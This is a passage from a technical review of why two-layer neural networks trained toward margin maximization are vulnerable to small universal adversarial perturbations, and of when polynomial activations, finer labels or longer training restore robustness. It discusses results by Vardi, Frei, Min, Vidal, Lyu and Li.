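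By the inequality in the second step, yᵢxᵢ·u is positive for every training point, so the linear classifier u·x classifies the entire training set correctly. The theorem thus concerns data on which nonlinearity matters only for robustness, and the networks at the KKT points do not gain that robustness.

### One perturbation for every point and every network

The vector z points in the direction of the label-weighted sum of the training inputs, and the proof's choice of η depends only on d, m, p and c. An attacker who has the training set can therefore compute z without access to the trained weights.

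Vardi and colleagues relate this to two phenomena observed in practice. A universal adversarial perturbation changes the predictions for many inputs at once. A transferable perturbation, found by attacking one network, also changes the predictions of others. In the theorem, z is universal up to its sign, because the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Adding it to a positive example would only increase the output or leave it unchanged. The perturbation is transferable because it works at every KKT point.

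The result does not depend on the network's width, because the proof only sums coefficients over all neurons of one sign. It also holds for any starting weights from which gradient flow reaches a small enough loss.

The network with the largest parameter margin is itself a KKT point, so the theorem applies to it too, and it is just as vulnerable to z. Gradient flow can converge to a KKT point with a far smaller parameter margin, but on these data that failure of optimization does not explain the non-robustness.

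Gradient flow converges to a KKT direction only as time goes to infinity, but the conclusion holds from some finite time onward. The attack moves the output from 1 to −1, so parameters close enough to the KKT direction still give the wrong sign.

### Larger training sets

The theorem extends to training sets of any size if few enough points attain the smallest output margin. The other points do not affect the weights at a KKT point, so they drop out of the proof. The conditions on number, length and inner products then apply only to the points on the margin, and so does the guarantee that z flips them. The remaining points can have any length and may form clusters.

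Vardi and colleagues ran experiments without such a limit. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, assigned labels at random and trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the training set had d^α points, with α between 0.5 and 1.5. At d = 1,000, the training set had about 32 to 31,600 points.

Training approaches a KKT point slowly because the gradient of the exponential loss almost vanishes once the network fits the data. In the experiments, the learning rate therefore increased by 10% every 100 steps, and training stopped only when the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. A point counted as being on the margin if its output margin was within 10% of the smallest.

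For each network, they then moved all the margin points along the direction of z and recorded the shortest distance that flipped all their predicted labels. This distance was much smaller than √d at every training set size. All training points were on the margin at α = 0.5, as the theorem predicts, and at least 92% were on it in the larger sets. When they fixed m = d and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, the distance hardly changed.

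The 92% figure means that one short perturbation flips nearly the whole training set, even when there are far more points than dimensions. It also means that the extension to larger sets does not explain the result. At d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, about 29,000 points are on the margin, while the extension allows at most 333, even if they are orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that a proof could avoid most of this restriction.

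Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with robust networks. The robust construction needs one neuron per training point, so the largest training sets would require more than the 1,000 available. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn beyond the training set and the networks could not have been accurate on new inputs. However, the measured distances are only upper bounds on the smallest input margins, since a perturbation tailored to one point could be smaller.

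### Clustered data and unseen inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the main limitations by studying clustered data. Each of the k clusters has a centre of length √d and a single label. An example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. Only the centres need to be nearly orthogonal, so examples from the same cluster can be close together, and there can be many more examples than dimensions.

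The exact condition, with p now the largest absolute inner product between two centres, is

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

In 10,000 dimensions, with orthogonal centres and σ = 0.01, the condition allows up to 26 clusters. With σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the centres, and even two clusters violate the condition unless d is at least about 1.4 million.

The training set must have at least k(ln d)² examples, which makes it very likely that every cluster appears in it. For 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 2,200 examples. If d is large enough, three results then hold with high probability:

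- Every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, whatever the width of the network.
- Some network with k hidden neurons is also accurate, and flipping its prediction on a new example takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.
- At every KKT point, a single vector of length O(√(d/(c²k))), added or subtracted according to the label, flips almost all new examples. Here c is the share of clusters with the rarer label.

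In the robust network, the neuron for a cluster with centre μ has weights 4μ/d and a bias of −2, so its ReLU receives about 2 for examples from that cluster and about −2 for examples from the others. The attack uses the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, so an attacker who knows the centres and their labels doesn't need access to the network or its training set.

The two vulnerable cases have the same cause. Frei and colleagues explain it using a linear classifier whose weights are 1/d times the label-weighted sum of the centres. Its output on a typical example has magnitude about 1 and its weight vector has length about √(k/d), so a perturbation of length √(d/k) flips the prediction. This classifier responds to movement along any of the k centres, whereas the robust network, near a given example, responds only to movement along one. Frei and colleagues prove that the networks at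 KKT points, although nonlinear, are also sensitive in all k directions.

The proof shows that the coefficients, summed over each cluster, are of the same order for all clusters. It uses this in place of the assumption that every training point has an output margin of 1, which need not hold for clustered data. If σ shrinks to zero, each cluster becomes a single point and the result reduces to the 2022 theorem, except that the bound on the number of points has a factor of 10 instead of 3.

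A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, stores the same data and is much more robust than the trained network. The network's non-robustness therefore can't be blamed on fitting the data with many parameters or on too little information in the training set. In the example with 10,000 dimensions and σ = 0.01, two examples from the same cluster are about 1.4 apart, while clusters are about 141 apart. Both methods classify new examples correctly. An attacker has to move an input a distance of about 70 to change the label the nearest-neighbour classifier gives it, and Frei and colleagues prove that the required distance is of order √d in general. For the trained network, it is smaller by a factor of order √k.

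Widening the network does not restore the lost distance. Earlier proofs by Bubeck, Sellke and others show that a network needs many parameters to fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant, which suggests that robustness may require a large network. Frei and colleagues contrast these proofs with their own result that size is not sufficient on clustered data, because the bias of gradient flow leads even a large network to a non-robust solution.

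In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) calculate the size of the gap for a network with one neuron per class, each pointing in the average direction of its class's centres. When the data is rescaled so that the centres have length √d, an attack slightly longer than √(d/k) flips the network's predictions, and any attack slightly shorter than that fails. The best possible classifier withstands attacks of length up to almost √(d/2). Network C is an example of their averaging network.

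With 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the distances are 19.6 and 70.7, a factor of 3.6. The guaranteed √d/8 is only 12.5 here, so it understates what a robust network can do. It exceeds √(d/k) only when k is above 64. The theorems by Frei and colleagues are best read as describing how robustness scales with the number of clusters.

### How far the results reach

Near-orthogonality is the most restrictive condition. If a single pair of training points has an inner product of d/10, the 2022 theorem allows at most three points. Images stored as non-negative brightness values generally overlap far more than this, because all their inner products are positive. Requiring the points to have length √d matters less, and Vardi and colleagues believe that approximately equal lengths would suffice.

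The two-point problem that Smorodinsky and colleagues study shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail when its condition is not met. The inputs, −1 and 1, lie in one dimension and have an inner product of −1, so p is as large as it can be. The limit on m is then ⅓, so the theorem does not apply to any training set. The problem's only KKT direction has the largest possible input margin.

Frei and colleagues' condition also keeps the number of clusters small enough that, with high probability, a linear classifier can separate the two classes. They conjecture that non-robustness persists with many more clusters, when no linear classifier can separate them. So far the proofs cover only data that a linear model could classify, so they don't apply to most problems that call for a neural network.

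The extension to large training sets depends on few enough points attaining the margin, and Frei and colleagues remark that it is unclear before training when this will hold. The available measurements are not encouraging. In addition to the 92% on random data, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) cites earlier work in which a large portion of the CIFAR-10 images lay on the margin.

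All the theorems measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, but the gap can be larger in the ℓ∞ norm. For the two-neuron KKT point with 3,332 orthogonal points, changing 3,332 coordinates by 0.03 each is enough to reach the decision boundary, while the network with one neuron per point withstands changes of up to 50 in every coordinate. This example especially favours the robust network because each training point has a single nonzero coordinate. For other data, the ℓ2 theorems do not determine the ℓ∞ gap.

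Melamed and colleagues found a second source of non-robustness that doesn't require near-orthogonal inputs or limit the number of points. They assume that the training inputs lie in a subspace, leaving ℓ of the d input directions unused. Real images nearly satisfy this assumption. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. In the unused directions, each neuron's weights keep their random initial values.

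At any input in the subspace, including unseen ones, the network is therefore sensitive to movement out of it. With standard initialization and only the first layer trained, the part of the input gradient in the unused directions is very likely to have length at least

√(share of neurons active × ℓ/(2d))

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this is 0.35 in any dimension. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short universal perturbation in these directions flips the prediction if the network is narrow compared with ℓ and enough of the opposing neurons are active.

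This attack moves inputs out of the subspace, whereas the attack in the KKT theorems moves them along z, a combination of training inputs, and remains effective however long training continues. Moving out of the subspace exploits random weights left over from initialization, which no longer matter close to a KKT point. Margin maximization does not cause this vulnerability, and starting from smaller weights reduces it.

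The remaining restriction is that the proofs by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The 2022 paper lists deeper networks as an open problem. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treat deeper convolutional networks, but those networks have random weights. As Vardi and colleagues observed about earlier results of this kind, properties of random networks may not hold after training.

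For trained networks, the evidence on depth is experimental. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) trained several models on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, 12 of them positive and 8 negative. A two-layer ReLU network was non-robust, as expected. A four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were also non-robust, while a two-layer network with a polynomial version of ReLU came close to the best possible robustness. This is one synthetic data set, but it suggests that non-robustness requires neither a second layer nor the ReLU's kink. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the non-robustness to feature averaging, which also appears when one follows gradient descent directly instead of studying its limit.

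## When does margin maximization favour a robust network?

A class often contains several distinct groups of inputs, such as the 0s, 2s, 4s, 6s and 8s in the class of even digits. A network can use the same neurons for all the groups in a class or separate neurons for each group. On orthogonal clusters, ReLU networks trained on class labels learn shared neurons, which need less weight norm but make the network non-robust. With a different activation function, separate neurons can need less weight norm than shared ones, and the network with the largest parameter margin is then also robust. More detailed labels can also lead gradient descent to learn separate neurons.

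### Neurons that average the clusters of a class

*Feature Averaging*, by Li, Pan, Lyu and Li, analyses gradient descent on clustered data like that of Frei and colleagues, with k cluster centres of length √d. Here the centres are exactly orthogonal, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, so the noise vector is about as long as a centre. The training labels give each point's class but not its cluster.

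The network is a two-layer ReLU network with biases. Its output weights stay frozen, half of them positive and half negative, and training starts from tiny random weights. The paper proves that after a finite number of steps, every neuron's weight vector is close to

λ Σⱼ μⱼ / d

where μⱼ runs over the centres of the neuron's own class and λ is the same for all neurons. The biases stay small. However many neurons the network has, it therefore behaves as if it had two, one for each class, and each gives equal weight to all the clusters of its class.

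This network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) flip almost all of them. The attack again moves the input along the label-weighted sum of the centres. This changes the input's inner product with each centre only slightly, but each neuron adds up the changes for its whole class. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, √(d/k) is 17.5, while a boundary could be as far as 39 from every centre.

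Unlike the theorems about KKT points, this result describes finite training, so the non-robustness appears long before the weights approach a KKT point. The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. For 10 clusters, ignoring constants, that is ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The paper notes that these requirements may not be the weakest possible. In its simulation, 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions with 1,000 examples were enough for the neurons to average.

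### What finer labels change

The same paper proves that gradient descent learns separate neurons for different clusters if the labels identify each example's cluster. The network now has k outputs, one per cluster, each computed by its own small group of ReLU neurons without biases. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the network predicts the positive or negative class according to which class's clusters have the higher total probability. After enough training, each neuron's weight vector points at the centre of its cluster, and the predicted class withstands perturbations of order √d.

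With class labels, a neuron that responds to every cluster in its class reduces the loss on all of them. If the network is trained on cluster labels instead, the score for an example's own cluster must exceed the scores for all other clusters, including those in the same class, so a neuron that also responds to examples from neighbouring clusters raises the loss.

However, finer labels do not guarantee this solution. *Feature Averaging* gives a counterexample in which the weight vector for cluster j is μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. At the centre of cluster j, the score for cluster j is 2d, the scores for the other clusters in its class are d, and those for the opposite class are 0. The correct cluster has the highest score, and the loss is tiny. But the weight vectors in a class all contain the same sum of centres, so an attacker can lower all the scores for that class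 together, and the network fails at radius √(d/k), as the averaging network does.

Margin maximization disfavours this solution because it needs larger weights to achieve the same smallest gap between scores. If a class has k₊ clusters, each weight vector in this solution contains its own centre twice and the others once, so its squared length is (k₊ + 3)d. A vector that consists of μⱼ alone has squared length d. Both versions beat the nearest competing score by d, but with five clusters in the class, the averaged version uses eight times the squared weight norm.

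### Separate neurons are not sufficient

Giving each cluster its own neuron does not make a network robust if the network simply sums the neurons' outputs. Suppose each cluster has one bias-free ReLU neuron pointing at its centre, and the network adds the outputs for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. At the centre of a positive cluster, the neurons of all k₋ negative clusters are at their kinks. An attacker can move the input a short distance towards every negative centre at once, and away from the positive centre, so the decision boundary is only √(d/(1 + k₋)) away.

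Network B from the earlier comparison of three networks is an example of this. Network A also has separate neurons, but its negative biases keep each one inactive near the other points.

Like these biases, the softmax keeps many small responses from adding up to a large one. For example, with five positive and five negative clusters, an input at a positive centre might score 10 for its own cluster and 0 for the rest. The attack just described lowers its own score to 8.33 and raises each of the five negative scores to 1.67. Adding up the scores gives a tie, since 5 × 1.67 ≈ 8.33. The softmax sums exponentials instead, and e^8.33 ≈ 4,160 is far larger than 5 × e^1.67 ≈ 26.

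In its robustness experiments, *Feature Averaging* compares networks trained on 2 labels and on 10 labels by summing the scores of the five positive classes and subtracting those of the five negative classes, without a softmax. For an input exactly at a cluster centre in the synthetic data, the formula above shows that separate neurons with this readout withstand perturbations of 0.41 times the centre's length, compared with 0.32 times for the averaging network and 0.71 times for the best possible classifier. The experiment therefore shows less benefit from finer labels than the theorem does.

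Even so, the networks trained on 10 labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 attack on all three data sets (the synthetic clusters, MNIST and CIFAR-10). The two classes were even and odd digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the first five and last five categories in CIFAR-10. For both image sets, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, from scratch.

ResNet18 is not homogeneous, so the theory does not cover it. The comparison does not isolate averaging as the cause either, because ten labels also give a network more information about each image.

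The weights give more direct evidence of averaging. On CIFAR-10, Li and coauthors froze a pre-trained ResNet18 up to its last layer and trained a two-layer ReLU network on its features. They defined each category's centre as its mean feature vector. When they trained with 2 labels, each covering five categories, each neuron's weights had nearly equal cosine similarity to all five centres of its class, whereas with 10 labels each neuron's weights aligned with one centre. But ResNet18 had already been trained on CIFAR-10, so its features probably separated the categories far better than the raw pixels do.

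### A polynomial activation

Min and Vidal keep the class labels and change the activation function. Their 2024 paper studies the network

fₚ(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ [wⱼ·x]₊^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1)

which is a bias-free ReLU network when p = 1. The division by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1) keeps the network homogeneous of order 2 for every p. Tripling wⱼ multiplies the numerator by 3^p and the denominator by 3^(p−1), so the neuron's activity only triples, as with ReLU.

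For an input x of length 1, the neuron's activity is that of a ReLU neuron multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and wⱼ. At p = 3, an input at 45° to the weight vector gets half the response of a ReLU neuron, and one at 60° gets a quarter. An input aligned with the weight vector gets the same response from both neurons.

The data again come from clusters, which Min and Vidal call subclasses. There are K of them, K₁ positive and K₂ negative, and their centres are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1. All distances below are therefore in units of a centre's length. Min and Vidal compare two classifiers:

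- The averaging classifier has one ReLU neuron per class, pointing in the average direction of the class's centres.
- The separating classifier is Σ [μₖ·x]₊^p over the positive subclasses minus the same sum over the negative ones.

In these units, the averaging classifier fails at a radius of about 1/√K, or about 0.1 with 100 subclasses. Min and Vidal prove that, for p ≥ 2 and small noise, the separating classifier withstands perturbations of almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

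The exponent matters because it determines what an attacker gains by spreading a perturbation. Suppose the attacker moves a total distance b, divided equally among the directions of n opposing subclasses. The input then moves b/√n along each of them, and the opposing neurons respond with

n × (b/√n)^p = b^p × n^(1−p/2)

At p = 1, spreading a perturbation over 100 subclasses makes the response 10 times as large. At p = 2 it makes no difference, and at p = 3 it makes the response a tenth as large. The best attack at p = 3 therefore moves straight towards a single opposing centre and has to cover half the distance to it.

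### The weight cost of averaging and separating

The training points in the following calculation are the exact centres, and the goal is to find the network with the smallest weight norm that has an output margin of 1 at each of them. As in a ReLU network, a neuron adds |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ to ½‖θ‖² when its weights are rescaled to minimize the norm without changing its output.

A neuron that points at a single centre outputs |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ there, so |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ must be 1 for the output to reach 1. Covering a class of K₁ subclasses with separate neurons therefore requires these products to sum to K₁. A neuron in the average direction has a cosine of 1/√K₁ with every centre in its class, so it outputs |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ / K₁^(p/2) at each. It can cover the whole class alone, but only if |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is K₁^(p/2).

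The table gives the costs and exact input margins for nine subclasses in each class. The averaging network here uses the same exponent p as the separating network, which leaves its decision boundary unchanged.

| Exponent p | Cost per class, averaging | Cost per class, separating | Input margin, averaging | Input margin, separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 3 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
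| 3 | 27 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Averaging needs a smaller parameter norm at p = 1, the two need the same norm at p = 2, and separating needs a smaller norm at p = 3. In this problem, a large parameter margin therefore goes with a small input margin for ReLU (p = 1) and with the largest possible input margin for p = 3.

No other arrangement of neurons does better. Let z₁, …, z_K₁ be the cosines between a neuron and the centres of its class. Their squares add up to at most 1, since the centres are orthogonal. The neuron's outputs at these centres add up to |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ times the sum of zₖ^p over the positive zₖ. For p below 2, the largest value of this sum is K₁^(1−p/2), reached when all the cosines equal 1/√K₁. For p above 2, the largest value is 1, reached when one cosine is 1 and the rest are 0. The network's outputs at the K₁ centres must add up to at least K₁, so the smallest possible total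 of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ over the class's neurons is K₁^(p/2) for p below 2 and K₁ for p above 2.

### Does gradient flow find the cheaper network?

On the exact centres, both the averaging and the separating network satisfy the KKT conditions, at p = 1 and at p = 3, so the conditions do not determine whether margin maximization favours a robust network. Which network training reaches depends on how the neurons change direction early on, while their weights are still small.

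In this early phase, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres at which it is active, minus a similar sum over the negative ones. Each centre's weight is proportional to cos^(p−1) of its angle to the neuron. Min and Vidal illustrate this with two orthogonal positive centres. Suppose a neuron lies between them, 30° from the nearer one. At p = 1, both centres have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average direction, 45° from each. At p = 2, the weighted sum points along the neuron, so the neuron does not turn. At p = 3, the sum points 18° from the nearer centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre.

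Their alignment theorem extends this to many subclasses. It assumes exact centres as training data and a small start with each neuron's two layers in balance. For a neuron near the average direction of its class, with cosines z₁, …, z_K₁ to the centres, the rate at which it approaches that direction has the same sign as

Σ zₖ^(p−1) − (Σ zₖ)(Σ zₖ^p)

At p = 1 this expression equals K₁ − (Σ zₖ)², which is positive unless the neuron points in the average direction. At p = 2 the two terms cancel because the squares sum to 1. For p ≥ 3 the expression is negative, so the neuron turns away from the average direction. The sign changes at the same exponent at which the required weight norms are equal.

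The theorem also states that neurons near a subclass centre move closer to it for every p ≥ 1. The proof of this claim works only for p > 2, and the two-centre example contradicts the claim at p = 1, where the neuron turns away from the nearer centre.

The 2024 paper proved how robust the two classifiers are and how neurons begin to align. It only conjectured that full training produces these classifiers, the averaging one for p = 1 and the separating one for p from 3 up to some limit. A limit is necessary because a very large p makes a neuron's response, and so its gradient, vanish at nearly every input.

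Min and Vidal supported the conjecture with experiments on 10 subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, 6 of them positive. They trained 2,000 neurons from initial weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. At p = 1, all neurons with sizeable weights pointed in one of the two average directions. At p = 3, each of the neurons with sizeable weights pointed at a single subclass centre, and every centre had at least one neuron pointing at it. Another run with 20 subclasses gave the same pattern.

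Later work proved both halves under additional assumptions. *Feature Averaging* proves the ReLU half with the output weights frozen, whereas in the conjecture both layers are trained. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the other half for every p above 2. When the typical noise length α is small, the trained network withstands perturbations of size √2/2 minus a term of order α^(2/p), up to logarithmic factors.

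This is nearly optimal. The paper also proves that, at a radius of √2/2, an attacker can defeat any classifier on a share of examples at least as large as the rarer class. With 12 positive and 8 negative subclasses, that class makes up 40% of examples. The classifier with the fewest errors on unperturbed data, which in effect picks the nearest centre, comes close to the same limit, so robustness does not require giving up accuracy on these data.

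The 2025 theorem uses the squared loss, which pulls the outputs towards +1 and −1, so the weights settle at a finite size. It is therefore not strictly a result about margin maximization. Min and Vidal explain that the exponential and logistic losses make the late phase of training harder to analyse. Their guarantee covers a limited window of training time.

The starting weights also have to satisfy strict conditions. Every subclass centre needs at least one neuron of the right sign that is closer in angle to it than to the other centres of its class, and no neuron may start near the border between two centres. Random starts violate the second condition in high dimensions, because random neurons are almost at right angles to every centre and so lie close to these borders. Gradient descent still found the robust classifier from random starts in the experiments. The initial scale has to be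 of order α^(8K), up to logarithmic factors, which is about 10⁻⁸⁰ for K = 10 subclasses and α = 0.1.

Small initial weights also matter in practice, though not to that degree. In the same paper's experiments, large initial weights left the network vulnerable, which agrees with Melamed and colleagues' result on directions that the data do not use.

### Results on images

Min and Vidal tested the polynomial activation on MNIST by training networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell even digits from odd ones. They subtracted the mean image and scaled every image to the same length, which made the cosines between images of different digits small or negative and so roughly matched the assumption of orthogonal subclasses. As p increased, the networks became more accurate under ℓ∞ attack, and for p above 1 their accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher than with ReLU.

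The neurons did not learn individual digits, however, so the mechanism in the theorems can't fully explain the gain. The hidden activations varied along more directions than in the ReLU network, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this is the reason for the gain. Training also differed from the theory in using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, and initial weights of ordinary size.

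The paper gives exact figures for a related task, identifying all ten digits. The table shows the percentage of test images the network classified correctly.

| Attack | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

The polynomial activation helps on this task even though every digit has its own label, so there are no hidden subclasses. For the ℓ2 attack of radius 1, most of the improvement comes between p = 1 and p = 2, where separating gives no larger margin than averaging. The improvement more likely comes from the network's weaker response to perturbations spread over many directions, which already leaves the attacker with no advantage on orthogonal data at p = 2. The accuracies for large p may also overstate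 robustness, because the attacks follow gradients, and at large p these become very small away from a neuron's direction.

For the other experiment, Min and Vidal used Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. They converted the photographs into features using a ResNet152 network trained on a different collection, ImageNet, then trained polynomial networks with 2,000 neurons on those features. Accuracy and robustness both rose with p. But to create subclasses, they had merged the 256 categories into 10 classes, each made up of categories with no common meaning. Ordinary categories may have fewer subclasses, or more similar ones.

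### When the cheapest network is also robust

With ReLU and class labels, the margin-maximizing network is robust if each class lies in roughly one direction, because averaging the subclass directions within a class then reduces robustness only slightly. If each class has a single subclass, as in the problem with training points at −1 and 1, averaging doesn't reduce robustness at all.

Margin maximization can also favour a robust network when classes have many subclasses, if the subclasses within each class are similar enough. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) study data in which two inputs have positive cosine similarity if they share a label and negative cosine similarity otherwise. They prove that, from a suitable small initialization, all neurons of a class that remain active end up pointing in the same direction u, the one that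 maximizes the smallest u·x over the class.

How robust this network is depends on the size of the cosines. Suppose the positive class has K₁ points of length 1, each pair with cosine c, and the negative points are their mirror images through the origin. The network is then linear, and its input margin is

√((1 + (K₁ − 1)c) / K₁)

This is at least √c for any number of points. For nine points with c = 0.5, it is 0.75, and no classifier can exceed 0.87. As c approaches 0, it falls to 0.33, while the upper limit falls only to 0.71. Averaging therefore falls far below the upper limit only when a class contains many subclasses that have little in common.

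For such classes, the minimum-norm network is robust if sharing neurons between subclasses requires a larger norm and small responses to many opposing subclasses stay small in total. On orthogonal centres, an exponent p above 2 meets both conditions. Similarity between subclasses reduces the extra norm that sharing requires. With nine subclasses per class and p = 3, neurons that point at the average of a class's centres need less norm than neurons that point at individual centres once the cosines within a class exceed about 0.14, provided the opposite class does not activate these neurons. Photographs stored as raw brightness values usually have much larger cosines, but subtracting the mean image, as Min and Vidal did, reduces them.

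## Does training longer move the decision boundary away from the data?

Training a network long after it has fitted its data can increase the input margin, but at a constant learning rate the increase becomes extremely slow. In the simplest nonlinear example, after t steps, halving the remaining gap to the best input margin takes roughly t² steps. Faster methods exist, but the proofs of their speed cover only linear classifiers.

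### The MNIST experiment

The original experimental case for training longer comes from Lyu and Li, who trained a homogeneous four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). But after 10,000 epochs, its parameter margin divided by the product of the layers' weight norms was still only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

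Progress is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li prove that, at a constant learning rate, the loss of a homogeneous network falls only slightly faster than 1/t. In a second run, they therefore divided the learning rate by the current loss. After each epoch that lowered the loss, they raised the rate by a further 15%. If the loss did not fall, they cut the rate by about 7% and repeated the epoch.

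This schedule brought the loss down to about 10⁻⁸⁸², which is too small for standard number formats, so the program had to track its logarithm. A constant learning rate would need more than 10⁸⁷⁰ steps to reach that loss. The table shows the network at five points in this run, and it classified every training image correctly at each one.

| Epochs | Training loss | Parameter margin | Test accuracy |
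|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li then attacked all five versions with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. On training images, each version had higher robust accuracy than the one before it at distances below 0.3. At larger distances, the first four versions kept this order, but the fifth was barely better than the three before it, and at some distances no better.

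On test images, the five versions were almost equally robust at distances below 0.2. At larger distances, the first four again improved in order, and the fifth was always clearly more robust than the first.

The parameter margin grew 21-fold over the run, but the last 2.6-fold increase, between epochs 935 and 10,000, improved robustness little or not at all at the larger distances. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant also changed during training. If the output near an image becomes more sensitive at the same rate as the parameter margin grows, the boundary stays where it is. They did not measure this constant but propose combining longer training with methods that limit it.

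Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings, and the robustness curves kept their shape and order. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, where the parameter margin rose as well, but they tested robustness only on MNIST.

### Two neurons and two points

It is hard to calculate how fast the boundary moves for a convolutional network, but Smorodinsky and colleagues do so for the two-neuron network from the earlier table, f = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊, with one training point at −1 and one at 1. Under gradient flow, the input margin approaches its largest possible value, 1, and gradient descent with a fixed step size η ≤ 0.5 has the same limit. But for almost all starting weights with an average exponential loss below ½, the gap between the input margin and 1 shrinks at the rate Θ(1/ln t), meaning that it eventually stays between two constant multiples of 1/ln t.

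The rate follows from the update rules. After the loss falls below ½, the first neuron eventually responds only to the training point x = 1 and the second only to x = −1. The two output margins are then u = w₁ + b₁ and v = b₂ − w₂. Each step adds (η/2)e^(−u) to w₁ and b₁, adds (η/2)e^(−v) to b₂, and subtracts (η/2)e^(−v) from w₂.

1. The output margin u grows by ηe^(−u) per step, so e^u grows by about η per step. After t steps, u is therefore about ln(ηt), and so is v. The difference w₁ − w₂ also grows like ln(ηt).
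2. The quantities w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ never change, because the updates cancel.
3. Near the boundary both neurons are active, so the output is (w₁ − w₂)x + b₁ − b₂. It crosses zero at x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).
4. As u and v approach each other, the numerator b₂ − b₁ approaches half the sum of w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂. By step 2, this is a constant.

The boundary's distance from the midpoint is therefore a constant divided by a quantity that grows like ln t. The only exceptions are starts for which the constant is zero, such as network C from the earlier table, (2, 2, −3, 3), and a random start has probability zero of being one of these. The same calculation applies to gradient flow, with ηt as the time, so finite steps do not cause the slowness.

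For example, suppose training starts at (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (2.5, 0, −0.5, 0). The numerator then tends to (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1, and w₁ − w₂ is about ln(ηt) + 1.5. For a gap of 0.01, w₁ − w₂ has to reach 100, which requires ηt to be e^98.5, or about 6 × 10⁴². With η = 0.05, that takes about 10⁴⁴ steps. The next table shows both margins during training from this starting point.

| Steps | Boundary | Input margin | Parameter margin |
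|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10⁹ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10⁴⁴ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The boundary starts at the midpoint because both biases are zero. But the point at −1 has the smaller output margin, so its neuron grows faster and pushes the boundary towards the other point. During the first 500 steps, the parameter margin more than quadruples while the input margin falls from 1 to 0.83. Later both margins rise, but the parameter margin approaches its limit faster than the input margin does, with a gap that shrinks like 1/(ln t)².

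He initialization, a standard way to start training, sets the biases to zero and draws the weights at random. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a bound for a small range of these initializations, with w₁ between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ between −0.5 and 0. From step 7/η onwards, the boundary at step t is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from the midpoint. Only about 0.15% of random initializations fall in this range, so the evidence for typical ones comes from their simulations.

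Of 10,000 gradient descent runs from random starts with η = 0.05, 2,368 succeeded, about a quarter, because both weights had to start with the right sign. In every successful run, the two neurons' updates eventually came into balance, as the theory predicts, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. The constant in the numerator was 1 or more in about 10% of the successful runs.

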